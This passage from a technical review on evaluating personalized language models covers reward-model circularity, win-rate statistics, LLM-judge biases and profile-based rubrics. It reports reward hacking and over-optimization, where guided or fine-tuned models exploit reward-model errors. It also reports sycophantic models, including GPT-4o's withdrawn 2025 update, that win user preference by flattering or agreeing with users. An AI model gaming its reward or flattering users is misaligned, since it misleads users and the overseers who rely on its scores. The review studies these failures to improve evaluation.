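The shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, while word overlap with the real titles rose by half a point. GenARM's win rate was almost the same, and its overlap fell slightly. This evaluation is circular because the reward model that guides the titles also scores them. According to Rezk and colleagues, earlier papers on guided decoding had used the same procedure and reported improvements from it. The near-perfect win rates came mostly from shared reward models. Apart from the alternating version of LoRe, the personalized ones had win rates between 48% and 74%, so circularity inflated their results less.

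The other metrics predicted overlap little better. Across the four LLM sizes, held-out accuracy, policy accuracy and self-judged win rate all had a τ between −0.19 and −0.02 with ROUGE-1. Rezk and colleagues interpret the negative values as a sign of reward hacking, in which the text exploits flaws in the reward model, but with so few methods, they can't be distinguished from zero. A clearer case is a shared reward model that averages its scores over all tokens. At 7 billion parameters, it had the highest policy accuracy, 78.4%, but its ROUGE-1 was 38.9, far below the unguided LLM's.

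The shared model and LoRe had ROUGE-1 scores within 0.03 of each other at every LLM size, despite their gap in accuracy. Perhaps λ was too small to change the words much. Rezk and colleagues chose λ using a combination of ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy, which would favor small values if strong guidance damages the text. In that case, the study shows that these reward models couldn't improve titles at any strength that didn't damage the text, rather than that accurate and inaccurate reward models steer equally well.

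With the two larger LLMs, putting examples in the prompt worked best. At 3 billion parameters, eight retrieved examples gave a ROUGE-1 of 46.8, against 45.2 for the best guided method. At 1.5 billion, guidance scored higher, 45.5 to 44.0. Using more than eight examples improved results further with the larger LLMs. Rezk and colleagues advise developers to use retrieved examples instead of published personalized reward models for LLMs of at least 3 billion parameters.

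This is sound advice for writing titles, but the test has limits. It compares each output with a single reference title of perhaps ten words, so replacing one word with a synonym can lower ROUGE-1 by about 10 points, even if the researcher would like the new title just as much. People may also prefer a title they wouldn't have written themselves. BERTScore penalizes synonyms less, and retrieved examples also scored highest on it at 7 billion parameters (72.2, against 70.2 without guidance), but it uses the same reference title.

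Titles may also depend more on the paper than on its author's taste, since no personalized reward model ranked them better than the shared one. The data may contain little individual preference for guided decoding to use. The examples could help for reasons unrelated to taste, such as showing the usual format of titles in the field or supplying technical terms from the researcher's earlier papers. A wrong-user control with titles by another researcher in the same field would separate these effects, but Rezk and colleagues didn't run one.

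### A benchmark that reports the opposite

*Personalized RewardBench* reports that accuracy on its preference pairs predicts how well a reward model works in practice. Its 2,830 pairs come from questions people posted online, each with a rubric listing what that person wanted from an answer. An LLM wrote the chosen response to satisfy the rubric and the rejected response to avoid it. Human raters gave the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the rubric and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses also scored slightly lower on general quality, at 4.3–4.7 compared with 4.9–5.0.

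The study tested six reward models in practice by using each to pick the best of 16 responses from a half-billion-parameter LLM or to fine-tune that LLM by reinforcement learning. A larger LLM then judged the results against the rubrics. Spearman's rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judge's scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for fine-tuning. The correlation was only 0.03 to 0.14 for accuracy on PersonalRewardBench, the similarly named benchmark of real users' choices.

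These correlations are no stronger than the Spearman correlations of 0.25–0.43 between held-out accuracy and policy accuracy on PRISM, which Rezk and colleagues call weak. With six models, a correlation needs to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. *Personalized RewardBench* gives narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty from having only six models. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark, about 54%, came second in both practical tests.

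The benchmark did identify the best reward model, which came first on all three lists. The benchmark's strongest results use measures that give extra weight to the top of the ranking, so they depend heavily on this one model.

| | Researchers' titles | Personal rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Personalized and shared, trained for the study | General, with no information about the user |
| How the reward influences text | Token by token | Best of 16 responses, or fine-tuning |
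| Size of the LLM that writes | 0.5–7 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Measure of quality | Similarity to the user's own title | An LLM judge's score against the user's rubric |

The choice of quality measure matters most here. In the rubric study, the same rubrics define the correct answer in the benchmark and guide the judge in the practical test, so some agreement between the two is built in. PersonalRewardBench covers users with different preferences, which makes it a weak baseline on this test. Because the reward models never see a profile, a high score means that the answers a model generally favors happen to suit these rubrics. The study reports this overlap and estimates its size. Without profiles, the best model reached 72–76% accuracy depending on the topic, whereas an LLM that could read the rubrics reached 98–99%.

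The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs. But one response in each pair was written to violate the rubric, and telling 16 similar answers apart is harder.

The fine-tuning results also show a clear case of over-optimization. The original LLM scored about 0.14 on average, but fine-tuning with two of the six reward models lowered the score to 0.09 and 0.08. One of these two fine-tuned LLMs scored 0.007 on questions about arts and entertainment. The training did not penalize moving away from the original LLM. The reward model that led to the worst result had ranked about 66% of the benchmark pairs correctly.

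### Where selection fails

Both studies average over users and prompts, which can hide reward models that work for some users but give misleading scores for others. Zhang and He examined this with news headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and topical posts from LaMP and LongLaMP, two collections of texts by known authors. A 4-billion-parameter LLM wrote candidates with examples from the user's history in its prompt, and a reward model picked one. Word overlap with the user's real text was again the proxy for quality.

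They found two kinds of failure. One, which they call collapse, is the correlation below 0.1 that reward models had for some users, because they gave nearly the same score to everything. The other is a negative correlation on particular prompts. Let α be the share of collapsed users, β the share of prompts with negative correlation among the remaining users, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ the average correlations on the good and bad prompts. The improvement from best-of-N is then proportional to an effective correlation:

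effective ρ = (1 − α) × [(1 − β) × ρ₊ − β × |ρ₋|]

For the shared reward model on headlines, the values are α = 0.33, β = 0.45, ρ₊ = 0.222 and ρ₋ = −0.214, which give 0.017. The reward model is moderately right on just over half the prompts and about equally wrong on the rest, so scoring more candidates hardly helps.

| Task and reward model | Collapsed users | Prompts with negative correlation | Effective ρ |
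|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, shared | 33% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Headlines, per-user | 20% | 33% | 0.09 |
| Headlines, per-user with variance | 0% | 8% | 0.47 |
| Reviews, shared | 0% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Reviews, per-user | 25% | 19% | 0.16 |
| Reviews, per-user with variance | 0% | 0% | 0.76 |

The version with variance predicts both a score and its uncertainty. During training, it assigns a high variance to examples it can't predict, which gives them less weight, so inconsistent data distort the scores less. Across the five tasks, this version recovered 51–84% of the gap between random and perfect selection. The formula predicted the measured curves with average errors of 1.7–4.4%, depending on the type of reward model.

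Selecting outputs with a reward model can give worse results than not selecting at all. When the LLM's prompt contained both a written persona and retrieved examples, using the shared reward model to choose among 30 headlines reduced the overlap score from 0.376 to 0.316, even though the reward model's own score would have improved.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of similarity measure, and a gain that changes sign between two reasonable measures is weak evidence of personalization. On headlines, the ordinary per-user reward model beat random selection by 8% on word overlap but was 2% worse on BERTScore. The version with variance was better on both, by 39% and 6%.

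Zhang and He's results are more favorable to reward models than those of Rezk and colleagues, probably for several reasons. Zhang and He's reward models choose among complete texts, which avoids scoring fragments. They were trained on candidates with known overlap scores to predict word overlap, which is also what the test measures. The users were the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories for each task. With only a tenth of each person's history, the overlap score on headlines was 0.134 for 5 candidates and 0.130 for 30, against 0.128 for random selection. With the full history, the score for 30 candidates rose to 0.179.

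### Checking the gain with other data

One remedy is to judge the outputs with a second reward model, fitted to other pairs from the same user. If Ana has 40 preference pairs, the developer fits a selecting model to 20 of them and a judging model to the other 20, keeping pairs from the same conversation together. If the two models' errors are independent, the judging model is no more likely to overrate the responses that the selecting model overrates than any others, and the measured gain equals the true gain on average.

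Two models trained on the same person will often share some errors, however. If their errors have a correlation of c and the models are equally accurate, the judging model will show a share of the selecting model's gain equal to

ρ² + c × (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.3 and c = 0.5, this is 55%, about six times the true 9%. Reward models fine-tuned from the same LLM may share biases, such as favoring long answers, so the judging model should start from a different pretrained model.

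The two models' scores can also be used to estimate, before any adaptation, how much of the measured gain will be real. If the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, this share is ρ², which equals the correlation between their scores for baseline responses to the same prompt. Shared errors raise the correlation, so it is an upper limit on the real share. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that at least 80% of the selecting model's measured gain is probably noise.

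Splitting the data leaves each model half as many choices to learn from. In Zhang and He's main task, halving each user's history reduced the improvement over random selection at 30 candidates from about 0.05 to 0.01. A developer can split the data only for evaluation and train the deployed model on all the pairs, but the evaluation will then probably underestimate that model's gain. Few users have enough pairs to train a reliable judging model, but the noise in these models averages out over many users.

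It also helps to increase the optimization strength, by raising N or λ, and plot both models' scores. If the selecting model's score keeps rising while the judging model's score levels off or falls, the adaptation has started to exploit errors. The developer can then choose the strength at which the judging model's score was highest and measure the final gain on prompts not used to make that choice.

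An evaluator can use the user's own writing instead of a reward model. The evaluator holds back some of Ana's recent emails or reviews, has the adapted and baseline LLMs write the same pieces, and compares the results with what she wrote. This comparison needs at least two similarity measures, given the headline results, and a wrong-user control with similar topics. The method suits tasks where the LLM writes on the user's behalf. When Ana asks a question, she usually has no answer of her own to compare with, so the evaluator has to ask her which response she prefers.

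## Measuring win rates against a non-personalized model

The most direct way to find out whether Ana prefers the adapted model's answer or the baseline's is to ask her to choose between them, and her choices over many prompts give a win rate. An LLM often judges in her place because it is cheaper and faster. What a win rate of 60% means depends on how the evaluator ran the comparison.

### Setting up the comparison

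Both models should answer the same prompts and start from the same base model with the same settings, so that only the adaptation differs. *UXBench Pro* does this by giving each assistant two prompts that are identical except for the user's profile.

The judge should see the responses without labels and in random order. Even then, a response may reveal that it is the personalized one, for example by mentioning Ana's job. An evaluator using an LLM judge can run every comparison in both orders and average the results. Suppose the judge gives response A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives B a 60% chance when B comes first. A's score is then the average of 70% and 40%, or 55%. In a pilot for *UXBench Pro*, the average bias toward one position was only 0.028, but reversing the order changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons. Presumably most of the changes canceled out in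 the average.

Order effects seem to have been larger in the past. *CARE* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping the responses reversed up to 30% of verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 and found that how often they chose the first response and the second differed by at most 4 points. But the two responses in these tests were identical, which makes "tie" the obvious verdict. Order may matter more when the responses are different but close in quality. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of speech models, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the response in the top position by 4.7 points.

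The judge also shouldn't have helped produce the responses. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that LLMs favor text they wrote, and perhaps any text they find predictable. Using one base model for both responses removes some of this bias. But if the developer fine-tuned the adapted model on text that the judge wrote, only the adapted responses will resemble the judge's own writing. A reward model that guided the writing is an even worse judge, as the 99.9% self-judged win rate on researchers' titles showed.

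### Ties

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, and the adapted model wins 45, ties 30 and loses 25. There are three common ways to turn these counts into a win rate.

| Treatment of ties | Win rate | Win rate if the models were equally good | 95% interval, 100 comparisons | 95% interval, 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not winning | 45% | 35% | 35–55% | 42–48% |
| Count as half a win | 60% | 50% | 52–68% | 57–63% |
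| Leave out | 64% | 50% | 53–76% | 61–68% |

The adapted model won 45% of the comparisons, tied 30% and lost 25%, so it won almost twice as often as it lost. When ties count as not winning, the win rate expected from two equally good models depends on the share of ties. With 30% ties it is 35%, so comparing the 45% with 50% would wrongly suggest that the adapted model was worse.

The other two rules keep the no-gain point at 50% but can give very different results. If the adapted model wins 7 comparisons, ties 90 and loses 3, leaving out the ties gives 70% and counting each tie as half a win gives 52%. The 70% describes only the 10 comparisons in which the judge saw a difference, so counting ties as half is better for claims about how much users benefit overall. Publishing all three counts is better still, because readers can then calculate any of the rates.

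The number of ties depends on the judge as well as the responses. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 called two responses equally helpful in only 0.1% of comparisons, and Claude 3.7 in 2.2%. When Claude 3.5 saw examples of a particular person's past judgments, the figure rose to 12.5%. A judge that almost never declares a tie has to pick a winner in close cases, and it may do so for reasons irrelevant to the user. Splitting the 30 ties in the example evenly would leave the win rate at 60%, but giving 20 of them to the adapted model because its responses were longer would raise it to 65%.

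Evaluators can also create ties deliberately. One method Soumik tested runs each comparison with the responses in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts disagree. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria brought the total improvement to 7.5 points. Even with these changes, which gave the best result in the study, the judge agreed with people only 71% of the time.

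### How precise a win rate is

The intervals in the table come from the variance of a single comparison. With half credit, a comparison scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and in the example the variance is

0.45 × 1² + 0.30 × 0.5² − 0.60² = 0.165

The standard error is √(0.165 / n), which is 4.1 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 1.3 for 1,000. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or 8 points for 100 comparisons and 2.5 for 1,000.

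A hundred comparisons are enough to show that a 60% win rate isn't luck, but not to tell whether the gain is modest or large. Detecting a small gain takes far more data. If there are no ties, an evaluator needs about 4,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50%.

As with held-out pairs, the interval is wider when several results come from the same user. With 20 comparisons from each of 50 users and a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same user, it grows from ±2.5 to about ±3.5 points. Random errors by the judge pull the win rate toward 50%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this. If Ana truly prefers the adapted response 70% of the time but picks the wrong one in a fifth of comparisons, the measured win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%.

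A pooled win rate also depends on which users took part. In *UXBench Pro*, an evaluator that knew each user's profile preferred the personalized response in 62.8% of comparisons with users who often gave feedback, but in only about 39% with users who gave little or none. The second group made up 65.6% of the population, so the pooled win rate was 45.2%. Weighting all five user types equally raised it to 49.9%.

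### Length, formatting and weak baselines

Soumik built pairs of responses that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, the second response was an expanded version of the first, about 2.8 times as long. In another, the responses had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points. Soumik reports the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted response minus the share against it. If this difference is b, the win rate with half credit for ties is (1 + b) / 2. The table gives these win rates, which show how well a model could do by changing only length or formatting.

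| Judge | Win rate from extra length | Win rate from markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% |

The length figures come from 50 pairs each, so they could be off by up to 14 points, and the results for Claude and GPT-4o are consistent with no length bias. The formatting effect is too large to be chance for most of the judges. They may prefer markdown because it is easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the same pairs preferred it only 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for every judge except GPT-4o. That human sample is small, and newer judges may behave differently.

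People also tend to prefer longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench*, the length bias was 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for LLM judges, so replacing the LLM judge with a person reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Participants in *PRISM-X* also favored longer first responses. Not all of this preference is bias, because longer answers are sometimes better.

Response length can also hide a gain from personalization. Most assistants in *UXBench Pro* wrote shorter responses when they had the user's profile, and the more an assistant shortened its responses, the lower the preference for its personalized version (r = 0.96 across seven assistants). GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that didn't systematically shorten its responses and the only one whose personalized responses won in all five groups of users, although it ranked sixth in overall strength. This is only suggestive evidence that length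 caused the losses, because shorter responses may be worse for other reasons and the sample is only seven assistants.

One way to adjust for length is to fit

P(adapted response wins) = sigmoid(a + b × length difference)

to all the comparisons. The sigmoid of a is then the estimated win rate at equal length. If the adapted responses are 100 words longer on average, b is 0.3 per 100 words and a is 0.2, the win rate is about 62% at the average length difference but 55% at equal length. The adjustment can remove too much, because some users really do want longer answers and giving them those answers is personalization. An evaluator should therefore report both figures. For formatting, it is simpler to convert both responses to plain text before judging, unless the format is part of what the model adapts.

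A high win rate can also come from a weak baseline. *T-POP* (2025) reports an average win rate of 94.2% for a method that adapts an LLM's output using feedback collected during use. The opponent was the base LLM without guidance, and GPT-4o judged which response better matched a given attribute, such as "concise" or "creative". The result shows that the method reliably produces text with the attribute, but not that a user would like the text more or that the method does better than adding "be concise" to the prompt.

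Fine-tuning can also improve the writing for everyone. Suppose the adapted model beats the untouched model 70% of the time, and a shared model trained on pooled preferences beats it 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the adapted model's odds of beating the shared one should be the ratio of their odds against the untouched model, (0.70/0.30) / (0.65/0.35) = 1.26, or a win rate of 56%. Real preferences don't always follow this rule, so it is better to compare the adapted and shared models directly.

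### Against a response written for another user

The wrong-user control works for win rates too. The evaluator gives Ana's prompt to the system twice, once with her history or profile and once with Ben's, and asks Ana (or a judge who stands in for her) which response she prefers. Both responses went through the same adaptation, so extra length, richer formatting and better writing affect them about equally. If the system isn't using anything specific to Ana, she will choose the response based on her data about half the time.

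In a movie-tagging experiment by Romanova and colleagues, a model answered 692 questions from users who weren't in the training data. It was right 50.0% of the time with the user's own history and 45.1% when the history was hidden. A developer could present this 4.9-point difference as the gain from personalization, but the model did about as well with a similar user's history (50.1%), a mixture of other users' records (50.3%) or a random user's history (49.6%), perhaps because it had learned to expect a history. The experiment was a single training run and measured accuracy rather than a win rate, but a win rate against a model without a history could mislead in the same way.

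As in the accuracy tests, Ben should have interests similar to Ana's. The evaluator should still compare the response written for Ana with the baseline's, because Ana might prefer her response to the one written for Ben and still prefer the baseline to both. *Less Is Personal* applies a similar rule when it scores user records. It credits a profile for being specific to its user only if the profile also does better than no profile, because a harmful profile can look good next to a worse one.

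### MyScholarQA

An LLM judge can be wrong about users even when the comparison uses the same prompts and the same base model. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) studies this with MyScholarQA, a tool that answers researchers' questions by writing reports from scientific papers. It infers a profile from papers the user picks, then suggests actions it could take, such as adding a section on metrics. Some are tailored to the profile, and others depend only on the question. The user selects or edits the actions, and the tool writes a report that follows them.

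For the first large test, Balepur and colleagues matched questions with synthetic users built from real authors' papers, which gave 291 test combinations. Four LLMs each wrote personalized and generic actions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which suited the user better. It chose the personalized actions in 91.3% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the LLM that wrote them.

Sampling error is only about 3 points here, but the evaluation was circular because the judge used information about the user that had shaped the personalized actions. The judge agreed with one of the researchers 93.3% of the time, but that researcher had to guess what a synthetic user would want. By another metric in the same test, 16–28% of the personalized actions conflicted with the user's question, compared with 7–11% of the generic ones, yet the judge still chose the personalized actions almost every time.

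Real users had a more mixed view. In an earlier formative study, five students tried a first version of the tool and liked the personalized and generic actions about equally, at roughly 60% each. All five preferred the personalized reports to those from ScholarQA, the non-personalized system that MyScholarQA extends. That preference is encouraging, but it comes from only five people, who could probably tell which report was which because the tool highlighted the tailored passages. The results for actions don't strictly contradict the 91–95%, because the judge compared later versions of the actions and assessed which ones suited a profile, whereas the students said which ones they liked.

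Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. The participants brought five papers and three questions, and commented aloud while they reviewed their profiles, actions and reports. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. The interviews had no non-personalized comparison, so the 73% doesn't measure a personalization gain. The interviews are mainly useful for the complaints, which Balepur and colleagues sorted into types. The nine most common types are below, each with its share of all complaints about that kind of output.

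| Output | Error | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something to all the user's work that is true of only part of it | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a contrast that misdescribes the user | 12.2% |
| Action | Is so specific that it would restrict the report too much | 43.8% |
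| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format for the user | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% |

According to Balepur and colleagues, none of their automated metrics detected any of these errors. Some of the errors are side effects of personalization. An action can be too narrow because it follows the profile too closely, and a judge who checks actions against the profile will tend to reward this.

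They also tested whether LLM judges could have predicted the complaints. For each output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked, so always guessing "liked" is right two-thirds of the time. Four LLM judges saw the same material as the user, a definition of the error, and six examples. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked". Changing the number of examples or removing the definitions didn't help.

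This result is weaker than it sounds because the test sets were small. The percentages in the table imply that the rarest of the nine errors had about 18 complaints, or 54 outputs including the liked ones. On a set that size, a judge would have needed more than 80% accuracy to beat the baseline significantly. Balepur and colleagues also acknowledge that a different prompt or a reward model trained on more data might do better. Still, verdicts from a judge that can't clearly beat a constant guess are poor evidence that users are satisfied.

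Such judges are common in the field. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalization from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. All 31 evaluated their methods offline, and only two also ran studies with real users. One, *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, had eight users, and the other asked 1,233 users of a paper recommendation service how satisfied they were. The review's introduction counts 18 papers with synthetic users and 17 with LLM judges, but its appendix counts 14 and 18. According to the appendix, only 10 of the 18 papers with LLM judges checked whether the judge was reliable.

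### The user as judge

When users judge the answers themselves, evaluators don't have to guess what they want. Ideally, users judge answers to questions they actually asked, because they know what they needed. They may still prefer an answer in the moment that doesn't serve them well, and flattery is the best-documented reason.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the responses of a sycophantic model, which tended to validate them, about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% under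 an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An evaluator would have trouble telling this preference apart from successful personalization, since a well-adapted model should also make users feel understood.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose as responses went from critical to mildly affirming, then fell when they became openly sycophantic. Users are therefore likely to penalize a model that praises everything, but a model that leans slightly toward agreement could gain a few points of win rate without anyone noticing.

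The wrong-user control doesn't solve this problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often LLMs wrongly agreed with users. Adding the user's profile raised the rate from 16.6% to 21.7% on factual questions and from 18.9% to 30.5% on questions about the nature of AI. Another person's profile raised the overall rate by 0.35 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. If Ana compares a response based on her profile with one based on Ben's, the first is more likely to agree with her when she is wrong, and any votes it wins that way will look like a gain from personalizing to her.

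OpenAI found the same weakness in its own tests. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

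Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the new model, and it looked at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The users seemed to like the new model, and the offline evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-deployment evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive user signals. It later called this the wrong decision. Thumbs-up ratings were both a training signal and one of the measures in the A/B tests, so the evaluation was partly circular even though real people were judging.

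OpenAI is more cautious about memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. This doesn't establish that personalization caused the problem. OpenAI gives no win rates or other figures and calls its explanation an early assessment, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalization features.

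An evaluator can use an ordinary win-rate study to check whether the adapted model wins by agreeing with the user. Some prompts should contain a mistaken claim or a questionable plan by the user, and someone other than the user should mark which response agrees with the user more. If the adapted model wins 70% of the comparisons in which it is more agreeable and 50% of the rest, most of its advantage probably comes from agreement. The evaluator can also ask users separately which response was more useful, and ask again after they have acted on the advice, to help distinguish a better answer from a more pleasant one.

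## Rating how well a response fits a stated profile

Many benchmarks have no real users to ask, so the evaluator describes a user to a judge. The judge reads this profile, the prompt and one or two responses, then follows a rubric (a written list of criteria with a scale). The judge either scores a single response on how well it fits the profile, for example from 1 to 5, or says which of two responses fits better and by how much.

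### Three questions behind one rating

Suppose Ana's profile describes her as a nurse who likes short answers, and she asks how to compare two mortgages. One response begins by praising the careful planning that nurses do and runs to 600 words. Another explains the comparison in 80 words and doesn't mention her job. A rater judging whether the response uses the profile may choose the long one because it refers to Ana's work, while a rater judging whether it suits a person with this description should choose the short one. Neither rating shows which response Ana would prefer, since she might want more detail than usual about such a large decision.

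Rubrics often mix how much of the profile a response uses with how well it serves the user. *DeepPersona* (2025) has a judge score responses from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including "Personalization-Fit" and "Attribute Coverage". A response that mentions more of the profile presumably scores higher on coverage, which raises its average even if the user gains nothing.

The profile can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM extract attributes from the conversations of 77 real and synthetic users, and annotators flagged 1,225 of the 1,983 attributes as uncertain or incorrect. The most common fault, at 54%, was overgeneralizing, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. A judge who trusts that profile will reward a response that offers tips for learning French.

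### Predicting what users chose

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test of whether LLM judges can predict an actual user's choices. They gave four LLMs a description of a real person and two options, and asked which option that person would pick. The person's own answer was on record, and random guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | What the options were | GPT-4 | Range across the four LLMs |
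|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Texts, only one of which clearly reflects the person's traits | 94.6% | 79.6–96.4% |
| PRISM | Responses from LLMs | 72.8% | 65.6–72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Answers to a survey question | 63.5% | 56.9–63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | Reactions to a distressing news article | 59.1% | 50.7–59.1% |

GPT-4 averaged 72.5% across the four datasets, but only 65% without the Reddit dataset. Dong and colleagues point out that the Reddit task is close to checking whether a text matches a description, which is the question about profile use.

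The profile seems to contribute little even to the 73% accuracy on PRISM. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged the pairs knowing only each person's religion. The published counts add up to 723 correct out of 995 pairs with religion alone and 720 out of 991 with the full profile, or 72.7% both times. Dong and colleagues explain that one response in a PRISM pair is often so much better that the choice is clear whoever the user is. On OpinionQA, where response quality can't reveal the answer, the full profile raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

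People who didn't know the users predicted their answers about as accurately as GPT-4 did. Dong and colleagues asked crowd workers to predict 300 OpinionQA answers from the same profiles, with three workers per question. The workers' majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Both were probably limited by the lack of relevant information in the profiles, which Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. For example, knowing someone's profession may not help predict which drinks they like. A judge can therefore agree with human annotators and still be wrong about the user, because the annotators are often wrong too.

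### Letting the judge state its certainty

Dong and colleagues then asked each LLM to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and looked separately at verdicts with a certainty of 80 or more. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 was right on 80% of these and 60% of the rest. On PRISM, the figures were 90% and 70%. But only 16% of the OpinionQA verdicts and 12% of the PRISM verdicts met the threshold.

How well the method worked depended on the LLM. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on OpinionQA when its answer was marked certain (57%) than otherwise (58%), and Command R+ passed the threshold on only 2 of 3,015 questions. On the 300 questions that people also answered, GPT-4's certain verdicts were right more often than the people's (79% to 71%), but these figures come from 48 and 42 answers, so the difference could easily be chance.

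High certainty doesn't show that the judge used the profile. Given only the person's religion, GPT-4 still gave certain verdicts on 92 PRISM pairs, and 88% of them were correct. On OpinionQA, the number of certain verdicts fell from 480 to 10, as it should when the judge has almost no information about the person.

Dong and colleagues chose the threshold of 80 by hand for all four LLMs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set the threshold so that the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen limit. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web, and if that doesn't help, it passes the case to a person. This method is for checking whether answers are correct. A web search is unlikely to reveal what Ana likes, so a profile judge would pass more cases to people.

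Certainty stated as a number can also be too coarse for finely adjusting the threshold below which predictions are discarded, because LLMs tend to use only a few values. In an example from *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), reaching 98% accuracy meant discarding 39.7% of predictions, and the next lower available threshold discarded 23.6%. Using the probabilities that the LLM assigned to each digit gave many more possible thresholds.

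Discarding uncertain verdicts leaves mostly comparisons with an obvious winner, so the win rate describes perhaps a sixth of the cases. Leaving out ties has a similar effect. An evaluator who uses a confidence threshold should report how many comparisons passed it for each method.

### People and LLM judges on the same responses

The third stage of Zhang and colleagues' study tested fit more directly. In the earlier stages, they extracted attributes from real conversations, and three annotators voted on which ones should affect the answer to a given prompt. Five LLMs then wrote responses with and without the attributes the majority had chosen. The same three annotators and five LLMs saw the two responses in random order and rated which was better given each attribute. A rating of 3 was neutral, and each annotator gave 367 ratings on 80 items.

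| Judge | Average rating | Distance above neutral | Spearman correlation with the average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | 0.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 1.02 | 0.38 |

The human annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. On average, they rated the personalized responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude only slightly above neutral and those from Qwen and Gemma below their generic versions. Measured from the neutral point, the gains reported by the LLM judges were 2.3 to 5.8 times as large as those reported by the human annotators.

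The paper is inconsistent about which judge is best. Its text describes the open-weight judges' correlations as very low and says the proprietary judges do better. Its table gives the highest correlation to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that also had the most inflated ratings. The highest correlation is about 0.37 in both the text and the table.

That sounds poor, but the annotators' own ratings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.325 with each other. If every rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a fourth annotator's ratings would have a correlation with the average of the three of about

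0.325 / √((1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3) = 0.44

The best LLM judges are therefore only a little worse than another human stranger at ranking these responses. Their larger fault is the inflated average, and a developer who reports a gain needs the average to be right. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, so 0.44 is approximate.)

The setup favored personalization in one respect, because people had already chosen the relevant attributes. Each annotator marked about 20% of attributes as relevant, while the LLMs marked 40–60%. A system that chooses its own attributes would probably use more irrelevant ones, and an LLM judge might not penalize them.

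### Rewarding mentions of the profile

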